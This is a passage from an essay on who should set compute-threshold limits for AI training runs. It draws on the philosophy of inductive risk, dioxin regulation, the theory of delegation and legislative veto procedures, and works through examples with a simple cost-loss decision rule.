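Anyone who exempts training runs below 10^25 operations has to accept that those runs are safe enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting any scientific hypothesis involves a similar decision. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people reasonably demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

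He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be, before they detonated the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough. They could use physics to help estimate the probability, but not to decide what risk to take with everybody else's lives.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A simple rule shows how it affects a threshold. Let p be the probability that a training run causes a catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of restricting the run. If the restriction would prevent the catastrophe, it is worth imposing when

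p × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives a cut-off of C/L, and the rule is to restrict when p is greater than that. If C is 1, the cut-off is 0.1 per cent when L is 1,000 and 1 per cent when L is 100.

Suppose experts agree that p is 0.2 per cent for a run of 10^25 operations and 2 per cent for a run of 10^26. A legislature that sets L at 1,000 should restrict both runs, and one that sets it at 100 should restrict only the larger. The EU and American figures could therefore reflect the same scientific findings but different values, though there is no sign that anyone derived them this way.

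The rule does not account for the possibility that a restriction may fail to prevent the catastrophe, because the developer could move abroad or a rival could train the same model. If the restriction removed only a quarter of the risk, the cut-off with L at 1,000 would rise from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, and the run of 10^25 operations would no longer be restricted. Some people would also pay more than the rule suggests to avoid an irreversible loss. Experts can help judge how well a restriction would work, but how much extra to pay for safety is a political choice.

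### When experts disagree about p

The rule suggests that experts could estimate p and elected politicians could weigh L against C. Rudner objected to a version of this idea, in which scientists only report how probable a hypothesis is and others decide whether to accept it. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

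This reply isn't decisive, since an expert can report a range of probabilities and explain how uncertain that range is. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She thinks these advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because their contribution to policy is much less straightforward than reporting a probability.

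Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives an example from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. Pathologists who later re-examined the same liver slides counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 the paper industry commissioned a review by seven pathologists, who could not agree on how to classify the slides and resorted to majority voting. The state of Maine afterwards relaxed its dioxin regulation.

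A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will probably understate the danger to the public, while treating them all as cancer will probably burden industry with unnecessary rules. Concealing which rats received which dose would normally help, but signs of liver damage on the slides gave away the two highest doses. Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they classify growths like these, as well as when they accept or reject a hypothesis.

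Researchers also disagreed about whether there was a safe dose. At the lowest dose, the rats did not have significantly more cancer than untreated ones, which could mean that dioxin is harmless below a certain level. But each group had only 50 female rats, so a dose that caused cancer in an extra 1 per cent of them would add half a case on average, too few to detect. Larger studies would reduce the uncertainty, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a study of 200 rats.

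AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide whether a partly successful cyberattack counts as a success. Their estimates of p are probably even less certain than those for dioxin, because they cannot run repeated trials of a catastrophe.

Even combining the experts' estimates requires a judgement. Suppose seven experts put p at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 per cent. The median is 0.5 per cent, but the highest estimate pulls the average up to almost 1.3 per cent. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, the training run would be restricted if the board reported the average but not if it reported the median. The average fits the rule better if all seven experts deserve equal weight, but somebody has to decide whether they do, and who should be on the panel.

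The division of labour is still worth keeping, provided nobody treats p as a pure measurement. Legislators cannot examine every slide or test result, but they can state the risk they will accept, and require experts to publish the full range of their estimates and explain how they treated borderline cases. Rudner thought objectivity depended on being precise about value judgements, which is a better aim than pretending to avoid them. One precedent is the regulation of chemicals that damage DNA, where Douglas reports that US agencies treat a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as acceptable. A similar figure for AI would be much harder to apply, but legislators would at least know what they were voting on.

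### The case for letting legislators vote

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a broader division of labour, in which citizens choose society's aims and leave others to do much of the work of finding the means. Legislators need not vote on every technical number under this division, but they have a reason to intervene when experts or ministers choose an aim while claiming to choose only the means. The hormone-disruptor exemption is an example, because the Commission narrowed a ban that the legislature had chosen.

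A compute limit mixes aims and means more thoroughly. If the enabling act does not specify how much risk is acceptable, the experts have to choose a value for C/L themselves, whether or not they write it down. A later vote on the limit gives elected members some say over that choice, but is a clumsy substitute for making it in the act.

Freeman and Stephenson argue that Congress could use the CRA to support an agency as well as stop it. An agency that wants to do something, but is unsure whether the law permits it, would issue a rule stating that the law does not. Congress would then disapprove the rule, establishing that the law does permit it. For example, an agency that wanted to lower a compute limit could declare that it had no power to go below 10^26. It could go ahead if Congress and the president cancelled that declaration, which would take 51 votes in the Senate instead of the 60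 that most legislation needs.

The method has a democratic advantage because members would have to answer one precise question and could not hide their position in a larger bill. It would also be more useful to agencies now than before 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The court decisions that Cramer describes approvingly also require "clear congressional authorization" for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and a limit that stopped the largest AI training runs could well be such a decision.

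But voters might think Congress had rebuked the agency when it had actually done what the agency wanted. Freeman and Stephenson acknowledge this risk, and that agreeing on the exact wording in advance would take effort. They also concede that Congress never intended the Act to work this way, but reply that senators already exploit procedural rules, including the filibuster, in ways nobody foresaw. That is a fair answer to a senator who relies on the filibuster, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants clear rules for deciding who may train the most powerful AI systems.

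The method would also settle only whether the agency had the power to choose 10^25, not whether 10^25 was the right number. A simpler reform would let Congress approve rules directly. Harvard Law Review's *From Destruction to Construction* argues for a new CRA of this kind, on the grounds that the present one only destroys rules. Notice & Comment's *The CRA and its Discontents* welcomes the attempt at reform but argues that the essay misunderstands the Act. Congress can use the CRA to restore a stricter rule by cancelling the one that weakened it, as in 2021, when it cancelled a Trump administration revision of emission standards for oil and gas.

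### The case for insulating experts

In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998), like Stiglitz, looks beyond expertise to explain delegation. He thinks politicians delegate mainly to make their commitments credible, because today's majority cannot bind its successors and politicians facing an election have little incentive to adopt policies that will succeed only after it.

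His main example is public utilities. Once a company has built a water network, it cannot move the pipes, so politicians may be tempted to win votes by forcing its prices below cost. Companies that expect this will invest too little. Between 1907 and 1922 nearly 30 US states created utility commissions, and some economic historians think they did so to protect investors from city governments. Investors are more likely to believe a promise of fair prices when politicians cannot easily overrule the regulator.

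A compute limit has the same problem, except that the public needs the protection more than investors do. A limit burdens developers immediately, while its main benefit may be preventing a catastrophe, and voters are unlikely to thank anyone for a catastrophe that never happened. Politicians will therefore be tempted to raise the limit before an election or when a foreign rival seems to be ahead. Other governments may also refuse to limit their own developers unless they believe the limit will last. Majone notes that governments that lack credibility can sometimes use coercion instead at home, but not abroad.

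Gilardi (2007) argues in *Same, But Different* that delegation makes a policy more credible only if the politicians who delegate cannot influence the later decisions. On this view, any veto weakens the commitment. That is probably true, but some vetoes weaken it more than others. MEPs use their veto on about one delegated act in 90, which leaves most of the commitment intact. The Congressional Review Act weakens the commitment more, because companies can predict when Congress is likely to use the Act and wait for the other party to take power.

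Some evidence suggests that governments behave as the theory predicts. Elgie and McMenamin (2005) found that the independence of French administrative authorities varied with the complexity of the policy and the need for credible commitment in markets that were opening to competition. This does not show that the more independent authorities made better decisions, or that people accepted them more readily.

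One reply is that independent bodies also make political choices. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2023), in *Reversing delegation?*, point out that central banks' interest rate decisions affect borrowers and savers differently. An AI board that chose its own balance between L and C would be committing to its own values. Central banks usually have a stated goal, such as stable prices, that people can judge them against. A board whose only instruction was to keep AI safe would have much more freedom.

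Majone's answer is to make independent bodies more accountable without making them less independent. In a later article, Majone (2000) warned that growing parliamentary influence over the European Commission threatened its credibility, and favoured giving more power to independent agencies. Publishing reasons and setting a clear goal would answer much of the objection. They would not help if most citizens still thought the board was accepting far too much risk, however well it explained itself. Elected officials must then be able to change the goal, even if changing an individual number is difficult.

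The independence of expert bodies may also be less fragile than its defenders fear. Thatcher and colleagues found that politicians who attack independent bodies seldom take away their powers, and often end up giving them more. But politicians may use controls they already have, as the US did when it stopped the World Trade Organization's appeals body from functioning by blocking appointments. An AI board with all its legal powers intact could likewise be unable to revise a limit because nobody had filled its vacant seats.

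### The estimate, the goal and the mandate

Whether the votes in these cases added legitimacy or politicised expert judgement depends on what legislators were disputing. Some thought the experts had the facts wrong, some rejected the goal, and others denied that the agency or minister had a mandate to make the decision. Thatcher and colleagues similarly distinguish disliking an institution's decisions from challenging its right to make them, and call only the second "politicisation". This section uses the word differently, because legislators can challenge a mandate without overriding anyone's estimate.

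Disputes about the estimates were often reasonable but seldom settled anything. Members of Congress had grounds to question the cost of a new water heater, and MEPs had grounds to question the starting year for soybeans. A veto improves expert judgement only if the experts can return with better evidence. Parliament at least asked for a new calculation, which the Commission is free to make. In the United States, the ban on reissue makes a better estimate harder to use.

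Legislators added the most legitimacy when they defended a choice they had already made. The hormone-disruptor veto restored the scope of a ban, and the failed objection to the diesel limits rested on a similar argument, which a court later accepted. In the case of the rules on protests, the Lords saw that ministers were changing the threshold Parliament had set, but left it to the courts to stop them. The payment app resolution is a weaker case, since its supporters complained about a size test that Congress had written into the enabling act.

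Votes are harder to judge when legislators oppose the goal itself. Republicans who cancelled California's waivers opposed moving drivers to electric cars, and some opponents of the water heater standard rejected any such standard. A disapproval resolution is a law, so it has as much democratic authority as the enabling act. But it leaves the act and its goal in place, and cancels a threshold for reasons unrelated to whether that threshold serves the goal. Such a vote can be democratically legitimate and still politicise the expert judgement. Openly amending the goal would be better, though in the US that would usually require the votes of 60 senators.

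In the dispute over online platforms, by contrast, peers wanted ministers to make a political choice that the government had largely left to Ofcom, and a little more political involvement might have improved the result.

The clearest politicisation came from local and commercial interests, such as the Georgia heater factory and the income of European soybean crushers, though the votes don't show how much these interests mattered. Fewer and richer companies would put the same pressure on an AI limit.

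### What silence proves

Most delegated thresholds never face a contested vote, so defenders of a veto procedure often have to argue that legislators consented by not objecting when they could have. The strength of this argument depends on whether legislators would have noticed a threshold they disliked.

Suppose a majority of members would oppose 10 of every 100 technical rules if they studied them. If members study all 100, they stop those ten, and their silence about the rest is good evidence of consent. If they study only a fifth, they will on average find and stop two. The other 98 pass in silence, including eight that a majority would have opposed. The chance that a majority would oppose a rule is 10 per cent before this check and still about 8 per cent for a rule that passes it, so silence is almost no evidence of consent.

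Legislators can also stay silent deliberately. Cramer quotes Representative Dennis Kucinich, who told a hearing in 1999 that Congress could "duck politically difficult issues" by passing broad laws and then blame the administration for the hard decisions. Majone describes this wish to avoid blame as one explanation for delegation. A legislator who says nothing about a compute limit may support it, may not have read it, or may want to be free to criticise it whatever happens.

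A compulsory vote means a legislature can't stay silent, but it doesn't guarantee consent. The Lords approved the protest regulations and the online platform thresholds while asking ministers to withdraw both. If peers could ask for withdrawal without blocking the regulations, approval by both Houses is weak evidence that a majority wanted them.

What happened before the deadline is a better guide to legitimacy than the lack of an objection. Hofmann, Coman-Kund and Xhaferri (2025), in *Assessing the Post-Lisbon European Union's System of Delegated Powers at Fifteen*, conclude that the Lisbon Treaty did not end the conflict over democratic oversight of the Commission's rules. They stress access to documents, early information and consultation while officials are still preparing a decision. A committee's decision not to object to a compute limit would mean something if the committee had received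 the experts' estimates, heard from their critics and published an opinion. That would take time, but much of the work could happen before the formal period began.

### Risks across borders and generations

A majority in one country can plausibly consent to a minimum efficiency standard for its water heaters, because the country's own people pay most of the costs and receive most of the savings. But an AI catastrophe could kill people who had no vote for the legislature that allowed it.

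The C/L rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose L is 1,000 when legislators count losses everywhere, and their country has 4 per cent of the world's people, roughly the American share. If they count only their own citizens' share of the loss, L falls to 40. With C still at 1, the cut-off rises from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent, so they would accept a risk 25 times as high. Even if they followed the experts' estimates exactly and represented their voters faithfully, they could impose a risk that people in other countries might reject.

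Restricting AI also affects people abroad, who may lose access to useful systems. Indonesia and Malaysia had no vote on the EU's palm oil rules, which affected their farmers, but they could challenge the rules at the World Trade Organization afterwards. Winning a case would not undo the harm to people abroad from an AI catastrophe.

A national majority therefore has a better claim to restrict its own developers than to let them risk everybody's lives. The restriction may still be wrong, but losing a benefit harms foreigners less than losing their lives, and a later legislature can lift the restriction. A treaty would give more of the affected people some representation, though its technical body would still need a mandate and a goal. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give up some of that representation for speed.

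Future generations cannot vote on a treaty either. Counting them could greatly raise L. If L rose from 1,000 to 100,000, the cut-off would fall from 0.1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, and almost any credible estimate of p would justify a restriction. Future people would also benefit from the medicines and wealth that AI might produce, so C would rise too, though probably by less if the restriction only delayed those benefits. Experts cannot determine how much weight future people should have. Legislators have no mandate from them, but they can at least state the weight they choose and defend it in public.
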